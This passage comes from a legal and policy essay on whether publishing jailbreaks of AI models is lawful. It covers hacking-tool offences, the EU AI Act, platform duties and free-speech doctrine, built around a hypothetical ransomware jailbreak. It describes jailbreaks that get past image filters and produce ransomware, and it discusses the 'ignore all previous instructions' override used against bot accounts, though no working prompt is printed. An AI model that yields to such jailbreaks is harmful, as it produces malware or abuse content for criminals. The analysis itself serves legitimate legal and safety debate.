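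If the group had stolen nothing and one member had only posted a prompt that got past the image filter, the racketeering claim and the claim about customers' contracts would fail, because both depend on the stolen keys. Most of the hacking claim would fail too, since anyone using the prompt would do so through their own account. The poster would not have put any load on Microsoft's computers or distributed images with the company's name in them. Microsoft even sued three users for using stolen access although, as far as it could tell, they had made no prohibited images.

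Trafficking in circumvention tools is the claim most likely to survive. Even there, Microsoft mainly describes its system of keys as the access control. It also asserts copyright in its filtering software and alleges that, by bypassing the filter, the defendants reached parts of its software otherwise closed to them. If a court accepted that theory, a posted jailbreak might count as a circumvention tool. But the defendants used stolen keys, so a judge could rule for Microsoft without deciding whether the filter is an access control.

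Microsoft didn't sue for breach of contract, presumably because the defendants were not its customers. Its customer agreement forbids people to "work around any technical limitations" of its products, so a customer who jailbreaks the service breaches the agreement and may lose the account. The agreement doesn't bind someone who shares a prompt but has no account.

### Offences of supplying hacking tools

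Many other countries have made it a crime to supply tools for hacking. The main treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, requires its members to do so, though they may opt out of parts of the rule. The UN's newer cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, contains a very similar article but needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

| Law | In force since | What it covers | What the supplier must know or intend | Would a text prompt fit? |
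|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | 2004 | Devices, including programs, designed or adapted mainly for hacking offences; passwords and similar data | Intends that someone use it for such an offence | Possibly |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | 2013 | Programs designed or adapted mainly for such offences; passwords and similar data | The same intent | Doubtful |
| Germany's criminal code, section 202c | 2007 | Programs whose purpose is such an offence; passwords and security codes | Is preparing an offence, or at least accepts that the tool will serve one | Doubtful |
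| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | 2008 | Any "article", including electronic data | Intends criminal use, or believes it likely | Yes |
| UK Fraud Act, section 7 | 2007 | Any article, including electronic data | Knows that it is made or adapted for fraud, or intends that use | Yes |

Prosecutors could apply the hacking-tool laws to Ines by arguing that her prompt helps people write ransomware, which they then use against other people's computers. They could also argue that jailbreaking is itself illegal access to Larkspur's computers. This second argument would make every jailbreak a hacking tool, even one that only gets the model to tell rude jokes.

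European law gives the second argument more support than American law does. Under the EU directive, illegal access means entering any part of a computer system without right by infringing a security measure, and a prosecutor could argue that a classifier is one. In Britain, the House of Lords held in 1999 that an employee's permission to view some customer accounts did not extend to others on the same system. But those accounts already existed and she was not allowed to view them, whereas Ines's ransomware did not exist until the model wrote it. A court would have to interpret "access" very broadly to cover the ransomware.

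Britain's section 3A is the broadest of the hacking-tool offences. A prompt saved in a file counts as an "article" because it is electronic data. Ines commits the offence if she supplies the prompt believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking or to help with hacking, even if she doesn't want anyone to commit a crime. She may find it hard to deny that belief if she posts a working ransomware prompt to 200,000 forum members. The maximum sentence is two years, and section 3A itself contains no defence for researchers.

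For other British crimes, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to assist a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. A person who doesn't intend to help is guilty only if they believe the crime will happen, and believing it is likely is not enough. The Act also has a defence for people who acted reasonably. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak after the provider has patched the flaw would have a fair chance of succeeding with this defence.

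German law protects researchers better than the wording of section 202c suggests. After security professionals challenged the section, the Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2009 that it doesn't cover dual-use programs, which have both honest and criminal uses. The section applies only if someone developed or modified a program for crime and showed this purpose outwardly, for example in its design or advertising. A program like the one FAR.AI built to compare models should therefore be safe, but a similar one that its maker advertises on a criminal forum might not be.

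The following table applies these laws to Ines's ransomware jailbreak. In the first four rows, she has no criminal purpose. The entries are estimates because no court appears to have decided such a case.

| What Ines shares | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with the code blacked out | Almost no risk | Almost no risk | Almost no risk |
| General description of the technique | Very low risk | Low risk, unless it is detailed enough to follow | Very low risk |
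| Ready-to-paste prompt | Little criminal risk; an untested civil claim under section 1201 | A real risk if she believes criminal use is likely | Low risk, since a prompt is probably not a program |
| Program that automates the jailbreak | A stronger civil claim under section 1201 | The same risk as for the prompt, or somewhat more | Low risk if it has honest uses and she presents it that way |
| Paid access for people who want ransomware | High risk | High risk | High risk |

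These laws already give prosecutors a good deal to use against people who sell jailbreaks, but it is much less clear how they apply to someone who posts one publicly for free to prove a point. A researcher with readers in all three countries may have to follow the British rule, which is the strictest.

### Child abuse material

Child sexual abuse is the main area in which a legislature has come close to banning the instructions themselves. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The Crime and Policing Bill extends this offence to guidance on making abuse images with AI, with a maximum sentence of three years. It also creates an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum of five years. The bill was still before Parliament in April, when Yan (2026) wrote about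 it in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

A person can commit the manual offence just by possessing the item, without intending that anyone commit a crime. There are defences for people who had a legitimate reason to possess it, or who had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained. If a post explains how to jailbreak an image model to produce abuse images, both its author and a reader who saves it could therefore commit the extended offence. A general-purpose jailbreak that does not mention children probably would not qualify as guidance on producing abuse images, even if an abuser later used it to make them.

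These strict rules also apply to people trying to improve the safeguards. Making and possessing abuse images is a crime whatever the motive, so developers could not test whether their models would produce them, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledges. Ministers therefore planned to authorize selected AI companies and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. An independent researcher like Ines would still not be protected unless a minister designated her or her employer.

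### Duties on providers

The EU's AI Act places duties on model developers, regardless of how the law treats people who reveal jailbreaks. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

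A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree, among other things, that their safeguards should withstand jailbreaking. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

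Neither document would help Ines much in the week after she finds a jailbreak. A "serious incident" means actual harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so a working jailbreak on a public forum usually isn't one until someone uses it to cause such harm. Larkspur has no fixed deadline for repairing the flaw and no duty to answer her email. If Larkspur ignored known jailbreaks for months, the Commission could treat that as a failure to reduce serious risks, but it would be judging the company's safeguards as a whole.

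California's law on large AI developers leaves a similar gap. It concerns catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that helps people write phishing emails falls far below those thresholds.

Britain began to address a different gap in its law after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. The regulator, Ofcom, conceded that it lacked the power to deal with the images because of the Online Safety Act's limits on chatbots. Ziady (2026) reported in February, in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*, that the government had since promised an amendment that would make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content or face fines. This would give providers a reason to patch jailbreaks that produce illegal images. The duty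 is less relevant to Ines's ransomware because it covers illegal content, not every answer that could help a criminal.

### When a platform must remove a jailbreak

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs platforms, defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a jailbreak post qualifies only if some other law forbids it. A platform isn't liable for hosting an illegal post until it knows that the post is illegal, and it must then act quickly.

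Under the Act, a complaint from Larkspur would give the platform that knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That should be easy when a seller advertises jailbroken ransomware and names the price. To judge Ines's prompt, however, a moderator would have to decide whether a paragraph of text is a program, what its main purpose is and what she intended. That would need a detailed legal examination, so EU law would rarely compel a platform to remove a post like hers.

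Under Britain's Online Safety Act, moderators must treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including what the poster knew or intended, and no reasonable grounds to think a defence would succeed. The Act also lists priority offences, which platforms must actively work to keep off their services. The list includes supplying articles for use in fraud, but not supplying hacking tools under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. A jailbreak advertised for writing phishing emails could therefore be priority illegal content. A jailbreak for writing ransomware might fall under the weaker duties for other offences, and perhaps only if the intended victims are individuals rather than companies.

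The same prompt can thus be illegal in a fraudster's advertisement and lawful in a researcher's blog post. Moderators who handle thousands of complaints a day have little time to tell the two apart. A platform can avoid this problem by forbidding all jailbreaks in its own rules, as long as it applies them with due regard to users' rights. The Digital Services Act also requires it to give European users specific reasons when it removes their posts. When Reddit closed its largest jailbreak community, it cited only Rule 8, which would be a poor model for these explanations.

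## When is a jailbreak protected speech?

Even if one of these laws covers Ines's prompt, she may have a right to publish it that overrides the law. In the United States that right would come from the First Amendment, and in most of Europe from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Both restrain governments, so they don't stop Reddit from closing a forum or Larkspur from cancelling an account, but they do matter when a company sues. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court treated a state court's award of damages for speech as an exercise of state power. If Larkspur sued Ines, she could therefore raise much the same objections as she could against a prosecutor.

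No court appears to have decided whether free-speech law protects a posted jailbreak. The best guide is rulings on murder manuals, encryption programs and hydrogen bomb designs, which are easier to compare when applied to the same post. Suppose Ines writes on a public forum that the AI company Larkspur advertises its model to hospitals as safe, that the model will write ransomware for anyone, and that the company has ignored her report for a month. She includes the jailbreak prompt, which still works and is ready to paste, but leaves out the ransomware. She asks for no money and knows of nobody who is planning an attack.

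### What the post expresses

Most of this post is ordinary criticism of a company and a warning to its customers. Larkspur's lawyers would probably concede this and object only to the prompt.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, gives good reasons for treating such details as part of the criticism. He argues that people believe specific claims more readily than general ones because experts can check them. He had once published three commands that gave some users of a Hewlett-Packard computer far more control than they should have had, and he suspected that many managers would have ignored a vaguer warning. When word spread that a Bic pen could open Kryptonite bicycle locks, the manufacturer first issued a bland statement, but later offered free replacements and expected to send out more than 100,000.

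The argument over Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5 was a dispute of this kind, since readers had no way to check them.

Volokh adds that silence about flaws is reassuring only if people are free to discuss them. If publishing a jailbreak were a crime, Larkspur's customers couldn't tell whether a model with no known jailbreaks was secure or had been broken by people who were afraid to say so.

Ines's prompt loses much of its value as proof once Larkspur patches the model, because readers can no longer try it. If she has to wait until then to publish it, the company can claim that the jailbreak was never serious. But she could ask an independent tester to run the prompt before the patch and vouch for the result. Readers who trust the tester would then have most of the proof without the prompt.

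Other jailbreak posts are protests. A private company's content policy can determine what millions of people get help writing. A novelist who posts a way around a ban on sexual scenes may be objecting to that power, and what she wants to write is usually legal. Others are satire. Someone who gets a relentlessly polite assistant to insult its maker is mocking the company, and sharing the prompt lets other people repeat the joke.

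*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes a more civic use. A social media user who suspects that a language model is running a propaganda account publicly tells the account to drop its instructions and give a cupcake recipe. If it posts the recipe, other readers learn that a machine wrote the political messages. If a person runs the account, the request merely puzzles them. Day and colleagues call this a nonviolent way to calm political conflict, but they have no data on how well it works, and their example is an unverified screenshot. They also warn that a bot that resists the trick may pass for human.

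This is closer to prompt injection than to Ines's jailbreak, because the user overrides the bot operator's instructions but doesn't ask for anything the provider forbids. A loosely worded ban on sharing ways to "circumvent a model's instructions" would still cover it, and would mainly help the propagandist.

### Speech or tool?

The case against protecting the prompt is that it works like a key, since a novice can paste it without reading it, let alone agreeing with it. Some jailbreaks found by automated search are strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. On this view, Ines's complaint is speech, and the prompt is a device she has attached to it.

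American courts have heard a similar argument about computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code, the version people write and read, was protected expression. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the appeal ended without a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests.

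The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it, under section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. The judges contrasted code with a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and decides to act. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, is broadly right to treat it as long established that code is speech, but that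 status did not prevent the order against Corley.

A program that automates Ines's jailbreak would be in much the same position as Corley's. Her prompt is harder to classify. It is in ordinary English, so people can read it and learn why Larkspur's safeguards failed, but it also works without that understanding. Volokh says plain-language descriptions of code are dangerous precisely because they communicate to humans, whereas a jailbreak prompt is unusual because it is plain language that is dangerous for what it communicates to a machine.

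Whether AI output is speech is mostly a separate question from whether a jailbreak is. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's answer, because the model's creators can't predict the answer and its users want something they haven't already thought of. These reasons don't apply to Ines, who wrote her own prompt and chose to publish it. But Salib also argues that outputs resemble tools for producing speech, such as loudspeakers, which receive weaker protection. A government could argue by analogy that a jailbreak is a tool for obtaining outputs and should also receive weaker protection.

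In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view, relying partly on the public's right to receive information. In one of his examples, *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller who didn't know that a book was obscene, because frightened booksellers would stock fewer lawful books. A forum that faced automatic liability for every illegal jailbreak post would likewise delete many lawful ones. Barthold also regards a model's guardrails as the company's editorial choices, which would protect Larkspur from the government but not from Ines. Writers at Lawfare also expect the usual First Amendment rules to cover AI output, but Ines's case doesn't depend on this because her post contains no AI output.

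### Incitement

The best-known limit on punishing dangerous speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after a television crew filmed him at a rally talking about possible "revengeance". The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

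Ines would pass this test easily. She urges nobody to commit a crime, and any attack could be weeks away.

The incitement test may be the wrong one, however. Courts insist on imminence partly because, given time, other speakers can talk an audience out of violence, but counterarguments can't stop a jailbreak prompt from working. Volokh points out that instructions mostly help people who plan their crimes, so they are just as dangerous when published months before the crime. Even so, he cites two federal appeals rulings that applied the incitement test to advice on tax evasion and on running a gang, and protected the speakers.

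### Instructions for crime

A court that declined to use the incitement test would probably turn to *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and eight-year-old son so that Horn would get the boy's $2 million legal settlement. Perry followed *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin.

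In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block a civil claim against the publisher of a manual for hit men for aiding and abetting murder. Judge Luttig's opinion opens with the manual's preface, whose author maintains that a hit man "fills a need in society". According to the Free Speech Center's summary, *Hit Man Manual*, the judges classed the book as preparation for violence, not abstract teaching. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal.

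Paladin stipulated, unusually, that it intended the book as a training manual for professional murderers. Oxford University Press notes that its defense relied entirely on an absolute right to publish such instructions. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book*, the ruling rested on the combination of detailed instructions, encouraging prose and the publisher's intent. Ines's post has the detailed instructions but lacks the encouragement and the intent. All three would be present if a seller advertised a jailbreak as ransomware for beginners.

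The Fourth Circuit considered the subject again in January 2026, in the case of Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer on Islam. A jury had convicted him over what he told a group of young men days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Harrison (2026), in *4th Circ. Frees Man Convicted For Speech After 9/11*, reports that the judges found his words deeply offensive but protected, because he had neither encouraged a specific, imminent crime nor explained exactly how to carry one out. Ines couldn't argue that her instructions were inexact, since a working prompt is about as exact as instructions can be. Her defence would have to rest on intent. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes the rule that the government may punish someone who helps a wrongdoer "with the intent to further an offense's commission".

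Volokh's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* discusses the federal law on bomb-making instructions, which also depends on what the speaker intends or knows. At least one website operator has pleaded guilty to breaking it, in 2002. Ines's public post would not break this law, but she would be in serious legal trouble if a reader wrote to her about a planned bombing and she replied with a prompt that unlocked the instructions.

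The government has taken the same approach to software flaws. In 2003 it asked an appeals court to reverse a hacking conviction for revealing a security flaw. According to Volokh, the government's position was that publishing a flaw could break the law only if the speaker meant to help people exploit it, rather than to press the company to fix it. Prosecutors conceded that they hadn't proved intent to help people exploit the flaw. Ines's post closely resembles that disclosure, and her month-old report to Larkspur would be useful evidence of her purpose.

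### Volokh's alternative to intent

Volokh doubts that intent is a good dividing line. A prompt is equally dangerous whether Ines posts it to shame Larkspur or to help a gang. Jurors can only guess her intent, and may assume the worst if they dislike her politics or manners. Someone who does want to help criminals can claim to be fighting censorship.

He starts instead with a broad category, crime-facilitating speech, which he defines as any communication that makes it easier or safer for some people to commit crimes or other wrongs, whatever the speaker intended (Stanford CIS, 2004). Ines's post clearly qualifies. Because chemistry textbooks and some detective novels do too, he would protect most of the category and let governments punish such speech in only three situations.

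He is most confident about the exception for speech to a few people who the speaker knows will probably use it for crime. A private message to a ransomware gang has almost no value to anyone else. The exception wouldn't cover Ines's post on a public forum with thousands of curious readers, even though she can guess that a few of them are criminals.

More tentatively, he would allow bans on publishing facts with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. Ines's prompt has enough use in research and criticism to fall outside this exception. Larkspur would argue that a jailbreak is equivalent to a password, but a password teaches nothing about why a system is weak. Someone can also prove that a password has leaked by publishing only its first few characters, while half a jailbreak proves very little. A machine-generated string with no explanation would be a closer case than Ines's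 prompt.

Finally, and again tentatively, he would allow restrictions on speech that facilitates extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack that could kill tens of thousands. Ordinary ransomware doesn't cause harm on that scale. A jailbreak that let a novice get expert help with a pandemic virus might, even though the prompt itself would contain no biology. A court would have to decide whether the exception covers something that only gives access to the dangerous information, and it would need evidence that the model really provided such help.

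Volokh wants to keep this last exception narrow because he expects legislatures to try to expand it. If judges accept a ban on bomb instructions, they may find it awkward to reject a ban on drug recipes, and then one on instructions for breaking into computers, which can also cause billions of dollars of damage. He accepts that protecting speech outside the exception may lead to some deaths.

He also doubts that bans work. After the suit against Paladin, people put free copies of *Hit Man* online, and the book became easier to get. But jailbreaks of closed models stop working, so keeping one scarce for two weeks may be enough, whereas a ban on a murder manual has to hold indefinitely. A temporary restriction is therefore more useful than he would predict, though the government has an obvious alternative, which is to press Larkspur for a faster patch.

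### Republishing somebody else's find

Journalists and forum members often pass on jailbreaks that they didn't discover. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host played a recording of two union negotiators' phone call, which an unknown person had illegally intercepted. The Supreme Court held that the host could not be held liable, because he had taken no part in the interception and the call concerned a matter of public importance. The Court followed earlier cases under which a state generally needs an interest of the highest order to punish someone for publishing truthful information they obtained lawfully.

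A reporter who received Ines's prompt could rely on this ruling even if Ines broke Larkspur's rules to find the prompt. The failure of a model sold to hospitals is surely a matter of public concern, but a court might doubt that the prompt's exact wording is. Several justices in the majority also stressed that the ruling was narrow.

Ines is in a weaker position than the reporter because she did the testing herself. If she had joined a private bounty programme, her position would be weaker still. Volokh cites a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a judge's conviction for revealing a secret wiretap, partly because people who voluntarily accept a duty of confidentiality have less freedom to disclose. Ines could still criticise Larkspur in general terms unless her agreement also prohibited that, as Anthropic's biology terms appear to do.

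### Stopping a post before it appears

So far Ines has published and then faced the consequences. American courts are much more suspicious of a prior restraint, an order or licensing system that prevents publication. The Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. One influential opinion would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

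The government did win such an order in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, in order to show that official secrecy was an illusion. The trial judge blocked the article and found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details. Volokh disagrees because, if the government insists that a secret is safe, only the details can show that an outsider has worked it out. Similar information then appeared elsewhere, and the case ended before an appeals court ruled.

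Ines needs her prompt for the same reason the magazine needed its details, and her prompt is far less dangerous. Judges would be very unlikely to find that another way to write ransomware meets the Pentagon Papers standard. A jailbreak that offered real help with a biological weapon could lead to another case like *The Progressive*. The government's argument might be stronger in that case, because building a bomb also requires an industrial base that few countries have.

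A law that required Ines to get an agency's permission before posting would be a licensing system like the one in *Bernstein*. A fixed waiting period with a fine for breaking it isn't a classic prior restraint, because nobody reviews the post in advance. But courts recognise that silencing someone even temporarily can do real harm, and Ines's proof may expire before the waiting period ends.

### Which level of scrutiny would apply?

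If Congress banned publishing jailbreaks outright, and the ban covered speech outside the recognised exceptions, a court would have to decide how strictly to review the ban.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech because of its content, and most such laws fail. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, with no less restrictive way of achieving the same result. Many laws survive intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the interest be important and unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that the law not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

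The government would ask for intermediate scrutiny and rely on *Corley*. It would argue that the ban targets what a prompt does to a computer, and that Congress does not object to any opinion Ines holds about Larkspur. It could add that in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, even though whether the law applied to a site depended on the site's content.

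Ines's lawyers would reply that the prompt is text, and that the government wants to ban it because of the information it gives readers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court demanded more than intermediate scrutiny for a ban on supporting terrorist groups as applied to people who wanted to give those groups training and advice. It upheld the ban but stressed that people remained free to speak independently, and Ines is acting on her own. Volokh also thinks intermediate scrutiny is wrong for such restrictions, because he regards them as content-based.

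Strict scrutiny seems clearly right for a general description of the technique, but *Corley* supports a less demanding standard for an automated program. Either standard could apply to the ready-to-paste prompt, but the better argument is for strict scrutiny when a criminal law covers posts like this one, in which the prompt supports a public accusation. The government's argument would be considerably stronger if Ines had posted the prompt without explanation.

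Strict scrutiny might not settle the matter. Volokh shows that the Supreme Court has used two versions of narrow tailoring, and they lead to opposite results for information with both good and bad uses. Under one version, a law fails if it blocks lawful uses along with harmful ones. Cities may punish people who drop leaflets in the street, for example, but may not ban leafleting to keep the streets clean. By that reasoning, Congress should punish the people who write ransomware rather than Ines.

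In other cases the Court has let a law restrict harmless speech because officials had no workable way to separate it from harmful speech. In one, a plurality upheld a ban on all campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, although most campaigners don't intimidate voters. A prosecutor could argue that a forum can't tell researchers from extortionists either.

Evidence of harm would matter under both standards. The government would have to show that the ban addresses a real problem, and none of the published misuse cases clearly shows that removing a public post would have prevented the harm. Judges sometimes accept predictions of harm where national security is at stake, as they did in 2010. They would be more likely to do so for a law limited to jailbreaks that help with biological weapons than for one that also covered jailbreaks that produce rude jokes.

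### The European test

Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and then lists the grounds on which a state may restrict it. The European Court of Human Rights first considers whether the state has interfered with expression, which it interprets broadly. In 2013 it accepted that even running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, fell under Article 10. Ines's prompt would almost certainly qualify. European judges therefore have less reason to decide whether it is speech or a tool, though its practical function would matter at a later stage.

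Suppose Britain prosecutes Ines under its law on supplying hacking tools, because she believed that a forum member was likely to misuse her prompt.

The restriction must be prescribed by law, which means the rule has to be public and clear enough for a person to foresee the consequences of breaking it, with legal advice if necessary. Ines could argue that nobody would have predicted that a paragraph of English would count as a hacking tool. She would probably lose, because the Court accepts some vagueness in statutes and the British offence expressly covers electronic data. A new offence of publishing a "high-severity jailbreak", with severity measured on a company's changing scale, would be easier to challenge on this ground.

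The state must also have a legitimate aim listed in Article 10. Britain would easily meet this requirement, because the list includes preventing crime and protecting the rights of others. Protecting Larkspur from embarrassment would be a weaker aim, although the list does include protecting reputation.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary in a democratic society, and most of the argument would be about this requirement. Britain would have to show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the penalty proportionate to its aim. Ines would stress that the public has an interest in hospital security, that her report went unanswered, and that her proof would have been weak without the prompt. The prosecution would answer that the prompt still worked, that 200,000 people could copy it, and that she could have let an independent tester confirm her claim. Britain's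 case would also be weaker if the jailbreak helped people do little that they couldn't already do.

Earlier decisions of the Strasbourg court support arguments on both sides. In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), it rejected a permanent ban on telling women about abortion clinics abroad. The ban was absolute, and women could find the information elsewhere. In the Pirate Bay case, the court found prison sentences of eight and ten months compatible with Article 10. The site's operators had taken no steps to remove links to infringing material despite requests, and the court gave that material less protection than political debate.

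On these facts, a European court might uphold a small fine for Ines, but probably not a prison sentence. In the United States, her lack of criminal intent would probably protect her from any punishment. European judges can uphold a penalty for knowingly creating a risk and adjust it to fit the case. Under American doctrine, judges more often have to choose between protecting the speech and leaving it unprotected.

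The law on temporary orders also differs. In the 1991 *Spycatcher* case, about a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, the Strasbourg court did not rule out prior restraints but required the most careful scrutiny of them. It accepted an early order against newspapers that wanted to report the book's contents, but found that the order violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A British judge might therefore be able to make Ines wait two weeks for a patch, but would have little reason to do so after someone else had posted the prompt.

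The likely answers change with the facts, as these estimates show.

| What happens | First Amendment | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines publishes only a general description | Protected | A penalty would very probably violate it |
| Ines posts the working prompt with her complaint | Probably protected | A small penalty might be allowed |
| Ines posts the same prompt after an effective patch | Protected | A penalty would probably violate it |
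| Ines sends the prompt privately to a known extortionist | Unprotected | Punishment allowed |
| Ines posts a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon | Uncertain; Volokh's approach might allow a ban | A ban would very probably be allowed |
| A journalist reprints a prompt that is already widely available | Probably protected | A penalty would be hard to justify |

The Convention allows different results in different countries. The Strasbourg court gives each state some latitude, called a margin of appreciation, which is narrow for political debate and wider for commercial speech. Germany's lenient approach to hacking tools and Britain's stricter one could therefore both comply. If a British court upheld a researcher's conviction, the researcher might wait years to learn whether the Strasbourg court agreed.

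## The case for and against new rules, option by option

Free-speech law rules out some restrictions on sharing jailbreaks, but legislators still have many options, including doing nothing. Both sides of the policy debate have serious arguments, though several of these support a different rule from the one people usually cite them for.

### Arguments for a legal framework

Someone who posts a working jailbreak bears almost none of the harm it does. Publishing a prompt that produces ransomware may bring the poster followers or a job offer, but if a criminal uses it to lock a dental practice's files, the practice and its patients suffer. Economists call this an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulation, because people tend to take too little care when others bear the harm.

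But Larkspur doesn't pay the dental practice either, and Larkspur earns money from the model and can repair it. So the argument supports rules for providers at least as strongly as rules for posters. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a US Senate bill from October 2026 that takes this approach. It would make developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. It would also cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. MeriTalk mentions no liability for people who post jailbreaks.

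This kind of liability could give Larkspur another reason to avoid receiving reports, and companies worry about such claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from leading models, though it later walked back its support.

Supporters of restrictions also argue that a working prompt is most dangerous before the patch, when waiting burdens the speaker least. If Ines waits two weeks, she can still publish the whole prompt, and in the meantime she can warn hospitals without including it.

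This is persuasive if Larkspur uses the two weeks and nobody else has the jailbreak, but neither is certain. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute's testers are unusually skilled, but some criminals and most intelligence services are too, so a flaw that an expert can find in less than a day may not stay secret for long.

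Voluntary norms leave large gaps. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies took a position, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. The sample includes makers of data science tools as well as model developers, so some of these companies may have little to jailbreak.

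Even good reporting channels can go unused. While developing the FLARE-AI reporting system, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, but only member firms have signed it.

But nearly all of these gaps are on the companies' side. A law could fill them by requiring companies to accept reports, without restricting any posts. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), however, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop. He was discussing a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their models down, but the point applies to reporting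 duties too. The worry is fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose programmes may already go beyond what a first statute would demand, but weak for a company that answers a report of a chemical weapons jailbreak with an automated reply.

Many countries already punish people who supply hacking tools, so there is precedent for an offence of supplying jailbreaks. But most of those laws require a criminal purpose, so the precedent supports a narrower offence than some advocates want. The laws also already cover many sellers of jailbreaks, so a new offence would add less.

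### Arguments against

Any restriction has to define a jailbreak, and in June 2026 even Anthropic and Moussouris disagreed about whether the Fable 5 finding was one. If officials can treat a request to fix code as a jailbreak, a programmer who posts tips on getting a model to review code can't be sure the post is legal.

A legislature could reduce the problem by defining the offence by what a prompt produces. It might cover only prompts that reliably get detailed help with a listed type of weapon across many different questions. That would exclude code review and rude jokes, but someone would have to test the prompts. No agreed standard exists for such tests yet, since the industry's draft framework covers only cyberattacks.

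Opponents also fear that restrictions would deter honest researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It also describes researchers who shared findings only with close contacts, or who had reason to choose tests that were less likely to cause trouble. The evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common this is. A criminal penalty would presumably deter people more than the loss of an account.

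AI companies' own rules already restrict researchers, even without a law on jailbreaks. A statute that protected good-faith testing could leave researchers freer than they are now, even if it also made them delay publishing a few prompts.

Another common objection is that restrictions may push sharing into private channels that outside researchers can't follow. But prompts shared privately on Discord in 2023 took months to reach the websites where novices looked for them. The objection is therefore strong against a rule aimed at small groups of experts, but much weaker against one meant to keep a dangerous prompt away from casual users.

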